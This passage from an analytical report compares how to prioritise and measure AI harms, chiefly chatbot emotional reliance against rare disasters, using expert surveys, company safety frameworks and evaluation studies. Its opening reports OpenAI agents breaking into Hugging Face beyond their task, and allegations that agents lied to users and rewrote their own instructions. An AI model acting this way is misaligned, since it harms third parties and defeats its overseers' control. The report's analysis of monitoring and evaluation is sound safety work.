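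The July break-in at Hugging Face did not fit the pathways that Chin had drawn less than a year earlier. Chin's cyber pathway involves a malicious actor using a capable model, and the pathway for sudden loss of control requires a superintelligence. Nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face, and the agents did not need to be superintelligent to break in. Chin does mention that AI agents could in theory carry out an attack without human involvement, but a developer who prepared only for the two scenarios in the diagrams would not have been prepared for this one.

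Under-reporting affects these incidents too. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August technical report. If a developer can learn of its agents' actions after the victim does, less noticeable intrusions may never be discovered. OpenAI says it has since been reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and has found nothing close to the July incident. Outsiders cannot easily check this, just as they cannot read the Tumbler Ridge conversations.

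The states' lawsuits against OpenAI could eventually bring out internal records on both kinds of harm, if they get far enough for the courts to order disclosure. The states allege that ChatGPT has harmed children, and also that OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies, lied to users and rewrote their own instructions. They want to stop OpenAI developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

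A handful of incidents cannot establish a rate, for the same reasons that 77 database entries could not. They do confirm that one step in a loss-of-control pathway can actually happen, since agents went beyond their task and attacked a third party. They are much weaker evidence about the later steps, in which agents would have to resist every attempt to stop them and do far more damage.

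## How harms are ranked: common harms against rare disasters

Researchers have to decide how much of their limited time to give each known harm. The usual rule is to multiply a harm's likelihood by its severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the risk management standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by this product and divide their efforts in proportion to it. The rule works well for house fires because insurers have decades of records on how often houses burn. Nobody has comparable records for harm to chatbot users or for AI-assisted attacks.

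### Multiplying likelihood by impact

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1.2 billion people use chatbots and that emotional dependence seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year, or 12,000 people. Suppose also that AI could help someone cause a disaster that would kill a million people, and that researchers put the yearly chance of this somewhere between 0.01 per cent and 4 per cent. The expected deaths would be between 100 and 40,000 a year, so the disaster could rank far below the common harm or well above it.

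The ranking also depends on how bad a case of dependence is compared with a death.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths a year | Larger harm if a case of dependence is as bad as a death | Larger harm if it is a tenth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | Dependence | Dependence |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | Dependence | Disaster |
| 1.2% | 12,000 | Equal | Disaster |
| 4% | 40,000 | Disaster | Disaster |

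In practice, the number of cases of dependence would also be uncertain. Distressed people may seek out chatbots, so researchers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten about how many cases a chatbot caused. The true figure might then be anywhere from 1,200 to 120,000, which covers most of the plausible range for the disaster.

Ten years without the disaster would do little to show whether its yearly chance is 1.2 per cent or 0.01 per cent. There is an 89 per cent chance of getting through ten years without it at the higher estimate, and near certainty at the lower one.

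Multiplying probability by deaths also gives a 1.2 per cent chance of a million deaths the same weight as 12,000 certain deaths. Someone might reasonably give the disaster extra weight if society could not recover from it, or give the common harm extra weight because it is almost sure to have victims, and the calculation does not settle which view is right.

### What experts estimate

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method to ask 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

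For each risk they claimed to know about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause within five years. Level 3, "substantial", meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties. Level 4, "severe", went up to a million deaths. Level 5, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, then assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

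These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe within five years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
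| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The order within this group means little, since only 0.05 points separate the top from the bottom and different people rated each risk. Average severity is also a poor guide to expected harm, because the levels are so far apart. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm (level 3) has the same average severity as one with an even chance of negligible harm (level 1) or catastrophe (level 5). But if all the harm were deaths, the first would kill at most 99 people, and the second would kill at least 500,000 on average.

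"Overreliance and unsafe use" is the category closest to emotional reliance, though it is broader. The experts considered health care highly vulnerable to it, for instance, because mistakes by medical AI can hurt patients directly. It ranked only 20th by severity, but eighth when all the experts, whatever their speciality, chose the three risks that concerned them most.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may stand out more to people outside the relevant speciality, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale did not fully capture. The second explanation seems likely for harms to chatbot users. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. Its descriptions of intangible harm mentioned wellbeing, but no area was specifically about mental health or relationships, so an expert who expected chatbots to leave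 millions of people lonelier would have had no obvious place to record it.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, and every risk more than a 5 per cent chance even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these probabilities, because the catastrophes would probably be correlated and they did not ask the experts about the combined chance. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85 per cent.

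Part of the explanation may be that the financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, whereas American regulators value a life at millions of dollars. An expert who expected AI to cause very expensive cyberattacks could report a high chance of catastrophe without expecting many people to die.

The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. Some had nominated themselves, people who study a risk may be unusually worried about it, and 79 per cent of the sample came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, often give extreme outcomes much lower probabilities than specialists do. But they found their results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms, to within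 a factor of ten.

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. But they defined catastrophe more strictly, and one tournament required about 800 million deaths. If both estimates refer to an event of that size, they imply between 80,000 and 2.8 million expected deaths. Even the low figure is close to the 60,000 people whom the invented common harm would affect in five years, so the lower probabilities do not necessarily put catastrophe lower in the ranking.

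This calculation depends heavily on very small probabilities. A forecaster who writes 0.01 per cent may mean "almost certainly not" and might just as easily have written 0.001 per cent, which would reduce the expected deaths from 80,000 to 8,000. The tournaments give good reason to doubt the panel's high percentages, but they can't establish which kind of harm is larger.

### What the next researcher could achieve

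A large problem isn't always the best one to work on next, because another researcher may achieve little if thousands of people already work on it or nobody knows how to reduce it. People who compare causes therefore also ask how tractable a problem is (how much of it additional work would solve) and how neglected it is (how little work it already receives).

Suppose that dependence and the disaster each have 12,000 expected victims a year. Research on dependence receives $20 million a year and research on the disaster receives $200 million. Suppose that a 1 per cent increase in either budget would prevent 0.1 per cent of the corresponding harm. An extra $1 million spent on dependence research would increase its budget by 5 per cent and prevent 60 cases. The same amount spent on disaster research would increase its budget by 0.5 per cent and prevent six expected deaths.

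Dependence is the better choice here by a factor of ten because it is more neglected. But if research on the disaster were 20 times as tractable, the same $1 million would prevent 120 expected deaths and the ranking would reverse. Dividing effort in proportion to expected harm, as ISO 31000 advises, would split the money equally because it ignores both neglect and tractability.

There is little evidence to replace these invented figures. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easy the risks would be to reduce, but their two scenarios give some indication. Pragmatic precautions reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by about 10 percentage points, to 7 per cent, and from weapons and cyberattacks by about 9 points, to 12 per cent. The largest reductions were for risks with high initial probabilities. The experts may have thought these risks easier to reduce, but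 a risk at 20 per cent also has more room to fall than one at 8 per cent.

The costs of particular safeguards are easier to find. Steven Adler estimates that a test for sycophancy costs less than $10, which makes harm to users look cheap to investigate. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its most capable models adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing they need. But the company would still have to fix whatever the sycophancy test found, and the monitoring system could be worth the money if it stopped one serious attack. To compare them, a funder would need to know how much harm each prevents.

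Neglect is also hard to measure. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies are responding to AI risks, quotes safety policies in which Google and Amazon discuss models that could copy themselves or automate AI research. These policies show that the companies are considering dangerous capabilities, but not how many people work on the risks or how much an additional person could contribute.

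### OpenAI's five criteria

AI companies have to decide what to test before these estimates improve. OpenAI decides by applying five criteria rather than multiplying probabilities by losses. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates meets all five. The three categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these capabilities before each major release and must have safeguards ready if a model crosses a threshold.

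Applying the wording to a novice's biological attack and to emotional reliance gives roughly these results:

| Criterion | What it requires | Biological attack | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Meets it | Meets it if deaths among many users can be added together |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Meets it, though tests cover only parts of an attack | Does not meet it at present |
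| Severe | A plausible way to kill or gravely injure thousands, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Meets it | Unclear |
| Net new | An outcome impossible at that scale, by that actor or at that cost with the tools of 2021 | Meets it for a novice | Unclear |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Meets it | Mostly does not meet it |

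The severity criterion does not clearly exclude slow harm, because OpenAI's definition does not require thousands of people to die in one incident or within a set period. If emotional reliance led to one additional suicide a year for every 200,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users (an invented rate), 4,500 more people would die each year. Under its definition, OpenAI could count those deaths together.

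The requirement for something new is also flexible. Biological weapons are old, and experts could already make them, but a novice's attack counts as new because the criterion covers who could do it and at what cost. People became dependent on gambling, social media and each other long before 2021, but by the same reasoning OpenAI could count a companion that talks to hundreds of millions of people at any hour as new.

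Measurability is a bigger obstacle. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests what a model knows about five stages, from the initial idea to release. A similar test of emotional reliance would reveal little, because almost any fluent model can foster it. The harm depends on how a model tends to behave over weeks and how a particular person responds. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests, but these assess a model's replies rather than a capability that closely tracks deaths.

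The final criterion is the hardest for slow harm to meet. Dependence is seldom sudden or permanent, and neither was Allan Brooks's delusion. The company can also change the model before most of the harm occurs. A suicide can't be undone, so whether suicides meet the criterion depends on whether "the outcome" means one person's death or the accumulating total. OpenAI seems to have meant disasters that leave little chance to act once they have begun.

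A risk has to meet all five criteria, and the only one that concerns probability is that the risk be plausible. A disaster with 100 expected deaths a year could therefore qualify while a common harm with 12,000 expected victims did not. OpenAI argues that its other safety work covers less severe harms, and that a high bar ensures the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A high bar is reasonable for deciding which capabilities need safeguards before release, but it is a poor way to divide a whole research budget.

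OpenAI also seems to apply the criteria less strictly to self-improvement than to other risks. It describes the possible consequences of rapid self-improvement as severe but hard to predict. The pathway from self-improvement to thousands of deaths is less specific than the pathway from a sycophantic reply to a suicide. OpenAI still has good reason to track self-improvement, because faster progress could overwhelm its ability to detect any other danger. But this looser treatment suggests that OpenAI uses judgement as well as its five criteria.

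### How persuasion left the list

Of the risk categories OpenAI tracked, persuasion was the closest to harm through conversation, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. The earlier version of the framework had committed OpenAI to publishing each category's risk level with and without safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that recent models had reached "medium" for persuasion. When OpenAI removed the category, it also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work.

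OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the category fit poorly in a framework for such severe harms and because many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its support for laws on tracing the origin of digital content, and said it would continue to study models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional wellbeing.

The argument about society is stronger for political propaganda than for dependence. Labelling AI-made videos may help voters, but it doesn't help a man whose chatbot keeps telling him he is a genius. OpenAI can change how its chatbot behaves without waiting for a law.

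Critics objected that OpenAI was becoming less cautious. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that key risk areas were "being downgraded and excluded", and warned that the framework's own list of changes was incomplete. The Delphi panel's later answers give the critics some support. Disinformation and influence was the third most common choice among the experts' top concerns, at 22.1 per cent, and false information was among the five most severe risks.

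The new framework had a place for risks that fell short of the five criteria. OpenAI lists these as "Research Categories" and promises to improve its threat models and tests for them. It moved nuclear and radiological risks there, explaining that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It could have moved persuasion there too, even if it deals with persuasion elsewhere. The criteria therefore explain why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, but not why it removed persuasion from the framework altogether.

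A model that reaches the "High" threshold in a tracked category must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. Because persuasion is no longer a tracked category, no future model can trigger that requirement by becoming more persuasive. Persuasion had been one level below "high" on the old scale, but nothing public shows that OpenAI expected a model to reach "high" soon or removed the category for that reason.

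OpenAI moved its handling of persuasion partly to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The company revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency and care, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Under the revision, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, which is good guidance for avoiding dependence. But OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully follow the revised text.

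On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. It also said that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability and that another model had broken into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. This is a weakness of any system that matches precautions to expected capabilities, since a wrong estimate leads to the wrong precautions.

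The rewritten framework does not appear to have been published by early November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still used the existing framework to class Astra as critical for cybersecurity. The five criteria of April 2025 are therefore the most recent public ones, and the reported reasons for changing them do not concern chatbot users.

### Manipulation at Google DeepMind and in European rules

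Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made a different choice and included harmful manipulation in its framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of companies' policies. Including manipulation makes it harder to forget, but the review also finds that the framework does not commit the company to testing at any specific frequency, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often anyone will check for manipulation.

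European rules treat manipulation as a systemic risk, regardless of a company's own criteria. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with its AI Act, names four such risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the same four. Manipulation is not listed in the company's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said at the time remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

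Even on that list, manipulation is the only risk for which OpenAI defines no tiers of capability. Each of the others has three, with examples of what a model in each tier could do. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" because the area is so new. That does not fully explain the omission, since OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory and published them anyway.

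OpenAI also argues, more convincingly, that monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing a model beforehand. An influence campaign may consist of thousands of harmless-looking posts, and only someone who can see many accounts will notice the pattern. Monitoring may also suit emotional reliance, because a tester with a new model can't observe a relationship that takes months to develop. But a company that relies on monitoring can still set a threshold in advance, for example by promising to change a model if more than a stated share of its users show signs of dependence.

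Manipulation can also be tested before release, though the results are hard to turn into a single threshold. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes tests with participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. The tests measure both the manipulative tactics a model uses and their effect on people. The results challenge the assumption that the two rise and fall together, so counting a model's tactics would not reliably measure its influence. The results also varied by subject and country, and the paper recommends profiling each model rather than giving it a single score.

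That advice is sensible but awkward for a company that must decide whether a model has exceeded a limit. The company could set a separate limit for each subject and country, or judge the model by its worst result.

A developer could follow the European list and run tests like those in the three countries without learning whether its chatbot makes people emotionally dependent. Those tests did not cover companionship. OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation refers to the strategic distortion of human behaviour, which could include a chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty for leaving, but its examples are influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to sway public opinion.

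## Measuring harm in conversations

Emotional reliance and delusion are psychological states, but a company's servers record only what a person typed and what the chatbot replied. Researchers can try to measure these harms by grading a model's replies, testing it with simulated users, scanning replies for risky behaviour, searching records of real conversations, or following the people who had them. Methods later in this list come closer to measuring the harm itself, but they also tend to be slower and more expensive. A developer can grade a thousand replies in an afternoon, while following users can take a year.

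### Grading replies

Suppose someone tells ChatGPT that they would rather talk to it than to real people. The chatbot could thank them and encourage them to keep seeing their friends, or it could agree that people are disappointing. A grader can tell which reply is better without knowing anything else about the person.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports tests of this kind on a new version of GPT-5. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies for three kinds of sensitive conversation. For each, it assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations and used automated graders to measure how often a model's replies complied with the guide. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

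| Subject | Compliant replies, previous GPT-5 (automated) | Compliant replies, new GPT-5 (automated) | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o (clinicians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Bad replies about emotional reliance fell from 50 per cent to 3 per cent in the automated scoring, a 94 per cent reduction. The clinicians found a reduction of only 42 per cent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they use different older models as the baseline, but the clinicians' finding is a reason for caution about the new model's automated score of 97 per cent. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the new model's replies the clinicians still judged bad. A 42 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 50 bad replies in 100 to 29, or from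 ten to about six.

The clinicians also often disagreed with one another. They reached the same verdict on a reply 71 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for two people tossing coins. When experts disagree about roughly a quarter of replies, a model can score 97 per cent only against a written guide that settles those disagreements. OpenAI used its guides both to train the model and to grade it, so a high score partly reflects how well the model has learned OpenAI's rules.

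The tests are still useful for comparing one model with the next. If a later model scored 80 per cent on the same conversations, OpenAI would know before release that something had gone wrong. But the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, because OpenAI picked difficult conversations.

Even a perfect grader could not tell from a reply how it affected the user. Ibrahim and colleagues treat this as a problem of construct validity. They also criticise most tests for assuming a single "universal" user. A reassuring reply might help someone having a bad week but deepen the dependence of someone who has stopped seeing friends. OpenAI's 97 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how well the model follows a guide to emotional reliance, but nobody has shown that it measures emotional reliance itself.

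### Simulated users

Tests of single replies miss harms that build up over a conversation. Testers can produce long conversations cheaply by having a second model play the user. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used this method to test Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or romantic partner.

They created nine characters. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and the ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. A clinical psychologist chose the most convincing descriptions. Each character then filled in short psychological questionnaires as a check, and all scored in the severe or clinical range for their condition.

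Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the characters. A separate program checked every message before Replika received it and requested a rewrite if the message was out of character. Each character first made small talk with Replika for 40 exchanges, because a companion app may respond differently to a stranger than to an established user. The character then acted out scenarios such as withdrawing from other people or drinking to cope with flashbacks, for up to 15 turns each.

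GPT-5 labelled 15.2 per cent of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. Most of the harm came from agreement. Replika supported or echoed the character in 90.9 per cent of its replies and set a boundary in only 1.4 per cent. When a character announced a risky plan and Replika responded supportively, the reply was labelled harmful 71.8 per cent of the time. In one case, a character with an eating disorder planned to go a whole day without food, and Replika promised its support.

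Replika gave no harmful replies in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, but 46.9 per cent of its replies were harmful in the scenario where a depressed character withdrew from other people. Its developers may have prepared for the most obvious danger and overlooked less obvious ones. Each scenario produced only a few dozen replies, so the exact percentages could easily change if the test were repeated, but a gap that large would probably remain.

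The overall figure of 15.2 per cent is uncertain because GPT-5 mislabels some replies. Juneja and Lomidze checked 250 of the labels by hand and found that 86.8 per cent were correct. But if about 15 per cent of replies are harmful, a grader that called every reply harmless would be right about 85 per cent of the time, so the accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 spots the harmful ones. If 13.2 per cent of all the labels are wrong, the true share of harmful replies could be as low as 2 per cent, if every mistake was a false alarm, or as high as 28 per cent, if every mistake was a miss. The true share is probably well inside that range.

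Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.ai and found a harmful share of 35.7 per cent, so the problem does not seem limited to Replika. Neither figure is an estimate of how often these apps harm their users, because the scenarios steered every conversation towards danger and simulated users cannot become lonelier or more ill. A model asked to play a depressed woman may also write what people expect a depressed woman to write. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that simulations flatten and misrepresent marginalised groups, but they still see a use for simulation where testing real people would be unethical. Studying relapse into an eating disorder is one such case.

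Some failures appear only in conversations much longer than 15 turns. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), three models replied safely to the first message at least 85 per cent of the time, but only 15 to 44 per cent of the time after about 100 messages. The simulated user was trying to extract dangerous advice, so the result shows that safeguards can weaken, but not how fast they weaken with a lonely user who has no such aim.

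### Detecting risky behaviour

A company can avoid unconvincing characters by examining real conversations, but it needs software to read them because there are so many. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, argues that this software should not try to detect harm. The software can read what the chatbot wrote, but whether a user is harmed depends on circumstances it cannot see, and the harm may take months to develop.

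Their detector checks for eight behaviours. In four of them, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or a human life story. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for its sake, presents itself as better than human relationships, promises to always agree with the user, or helps the user invade someone else's privacy.

To train and test the detector, the researchers provoked three models into producing such behaviour and collected 47,062 replies, most of which were harmless. In the best version of the detector, a fast, simple classifier picks out suspicious replies and a large language model then judges only those. On human-labelled replies, this version had an average precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 0.86 and an average recall (the share of real instances it finds) of 0.76 across the eight behaviours. A single person did the labelling, so the scores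 also depend on that person's judgement.

The researchers also tried the detector on real conversations. In logs from people who had reported psychological harm, 96.6 per cent of its flags were correct. In Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit, the figure was about 76.3 per cent. One difficulty there was role play, in which chatbots often narrate actions, because it is hard to say whether a chatbot that narrates a hug is claiming to have a body. The researchers checked only the replies that their software had flagged, so nobody knows how many instances it missed in either set.

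They also ran the detector on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large collection of everyday conversations with OpenAI's models. They report that the two-stage version flagged 1.5 per cent of replies and the language-model judge alone flagged 0.4 per cent. The two-stage version is supposed to flag only replies that the judge also flags, so one of the figures must be wrong unless the judge's verdicts varied a great deal between runs.

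The flags tended to cluster. In the logs from people who had reported harm, a chatbot that had just asked the user to stay for its own sake was 7.3 times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a company should look for patterns across a conversation rather than react to a single flag. This is sensible, though the clustering doesn't show that conversations got worse over time. The same figure could arise if some conversations were full of such replies throughout and others had none.

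A more serious limitation is the choice of behaviours, which the researchers restricted to those narrow enough to label reliably and visible in a single reply. The list omits telling users that their ideas are of historic importance, although this was common in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied. A detector that found all eight behaviours perfectly could still miss much of what ChatGPT told Allan Brooks. Akpinar and colleagues say that the list is incomplete and that researchers have yet to establish which patterns of behaviour predict harm to users.

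### Usage records and the problem of rare events

Companies also search users' messages for signs of trouble. Alongside its estimates for suicidal planning and for psychosis or mania, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Among 900 million weekly users, that would be 1.35 million people.

A weekly figure can't show how many people are affected over a year. The 0.15 per cent of users who show signs of attachment in a given week could be the same people all year, which would make the yearly figure 0.15 per cent too, or different people each week, which would make it 7.8 per cent. In the first case a small group would have a lasting problem, and in the second many people would each have a difficult week. A company would respond quite differently to the two cases, and it can find out which is happening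 only by following the same accounts over time.

These signs are also rare enough for false alarms to outnumber real cases, as they do in searches for would-be attackers. Suppose that 0.15 per cent of users show real signs of unhealthy attachment. Suppose too that a detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that it flags 90 in every 100 of them, and a specificity of 99 per cent, meaning that it correctly ignores 99 in every 100 other users. Among a million users, the results would be:

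| | Real signs | No real signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, about 12 per cent, are correct. OpenAI draws a comparison with medicine, where even an accurate test for a very rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

False alarms affect estimates of prevalence as well as decisions about individual users. Someone who counted the flags would conclude that 1.1 per cent of users had a problem, more than seven times the true figure. Analysts can correct for this by subtracting the false alarms they expect, but they have to know the specificity almost exactly. If they believed it was 98.9 per cent instead of 99, their corrected estimate would be about 0.04 per cent, and if they believed it was 99.1 per cent, it would be 0.26 per cent.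 OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, but its announcement gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its detectors.

A second test would greatly reduce false alarms. If it were just as accurate as the first, made unrelated mistakes and examined the 11,335 flagged users, about 92 per cent of those it confirmed would be real cases. However, the two tests together would miss 285 of the 1,500 people with real signs, compared with 150 for the first test alone. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because the tests would share some mistakes. For example, both could flag a novelist drafting a scene about a lonely character.

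The same arithmetic applies to Microsoft's precision of 0.86, which the researchers measured on replies they had chosen to contain plenty of risky behaviour. Such behaviour is much rarer in ordinary conversations, so a larger share of the detector's flags would be wrong there unless it made correspondingly fewer false alarms.

### Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations

The largest published search of this kind is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic. It covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. The researchers saw summaries of groups of conversations, which protected users' privacy.

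One scale measured a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs. That potential counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed the user's delusion about a government plot. The study found severe potential in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers usually could not tell what the user went on to believe, so this figure does not measure how often Claude actually distorted people's sense of reality.

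Sharma and colleagues looked separately for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator because of a belief that Claude had endorsed. These signs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about one in 2,100. The researchers think this is probably a lower bound, because many people never return to a chatbot to report what they did. But the figure could also be too high, because someone who already held a delusion might have acted on it anyway, and the transcript can't show what would have happened without Claude.

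The percentages make the ratings look more exact than they are. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, and a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. If moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, even a modest tendency to round up would considerably inflate the figure for severe cases.

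Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures can't show which chatbot is safer. OpenAI counts users in a week, while Anthropic counts conversations, so someone who has 20 conversations a week has 20 chances to appear in Anthropic's figures. The two companies also looked for different things, and people use the products differently. About 40 per cent of the Claude conversations were about software development, and under 1 per cent of those showed moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The share was about 8 per cent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot used mainly to talk about relationships could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude even if it behaved the same way.

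The study also gives a reason to distrust the easiest measure, whether users liked the reply. In conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. A company that relied on thumbs-up ratings might reward the behaviour it ought to discourage.

### Following people over time

None of these methods involves asking people how they are. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that did, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness,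 time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that is compulsive and has bad consequences.

People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The trial can't establish that heavy use caused these outcomes, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and also turned to ChatGPT more. The same selection problem makes it hard to attribute the distress of the heaviest chatbot users to the chatbots.

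The results for the randomly assigned features are more informative. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, the trial found that those given an expressive, caring voice were less dependent on it than those given plain text. Because this comparison holds time equal, it leaves out any harm the voice caused by keeping people talking longer (about six minutes a day, compared with about four for text). People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but less dependent.

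The trial also provides little evidence about extreme cases. The average participant spent just over five minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user about 28 minutes, whereas Brooks averaged more than 14 hours a day for three weeks. The trial was also too small to study rare harms. If a harm affects 0.15 per cent of people, a trial of 981 would be expected to include one or two of them, and a trial would need about 67,000 participants to include 100. Ordinary trials can therefore detect small changes in the average user but not rare disasters, which researchers will have to keep studying through case reports and usage records.

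### Comparison groups and longer follow-up

Participants in the trial became slightly less lonely on average over the four weeks, but ChatGPT may not have contributed. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the change.

Another trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), tested an AI programme meant to improve students' wellbeing and included a control group. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, probably because students were making friends, and it fell faster among those who had the programme. Without the control group, the researchers would have credited the programme with the whole improvement. A study without a control group could also miss harm, because loneliness might still fall among students using a chatbot that slowed them down in making friends.

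Four weeks is also short for a harm that may develop over years. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users twice, about 12 months apart. People who were heavily engaged with chatbots at the start tended to stay that way, and this continued engagement was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. Less time spent with other people in person explained most of the difference.

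That fits the common fear that chatbots displace friends, but people who lost touch with their friends may have turned to chatbots afterwards. The researchers measured engagement, time with other people and wellbeing together in the second survey, so the data can't show which changed first. Only 439 people answered that survey, and if those who had become most unhappy were less likely to reply, the results would understate the harm. The study is better evidence that attachment to chatbots lasts than that it makes people unhappy.

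### Making a cheap test valid

A company can't run a year-long study every time it changes a model. It could instead test each new model for a behaviour that a human study has already linked to harm, as Ibrahim and colleagues propose. For a chatbot that asks users to stay for its own sake, it could work like this:

1. Researchers randomly assign willing users to the existing chatbot or to a version that never makes such requests but is otherwise identical.
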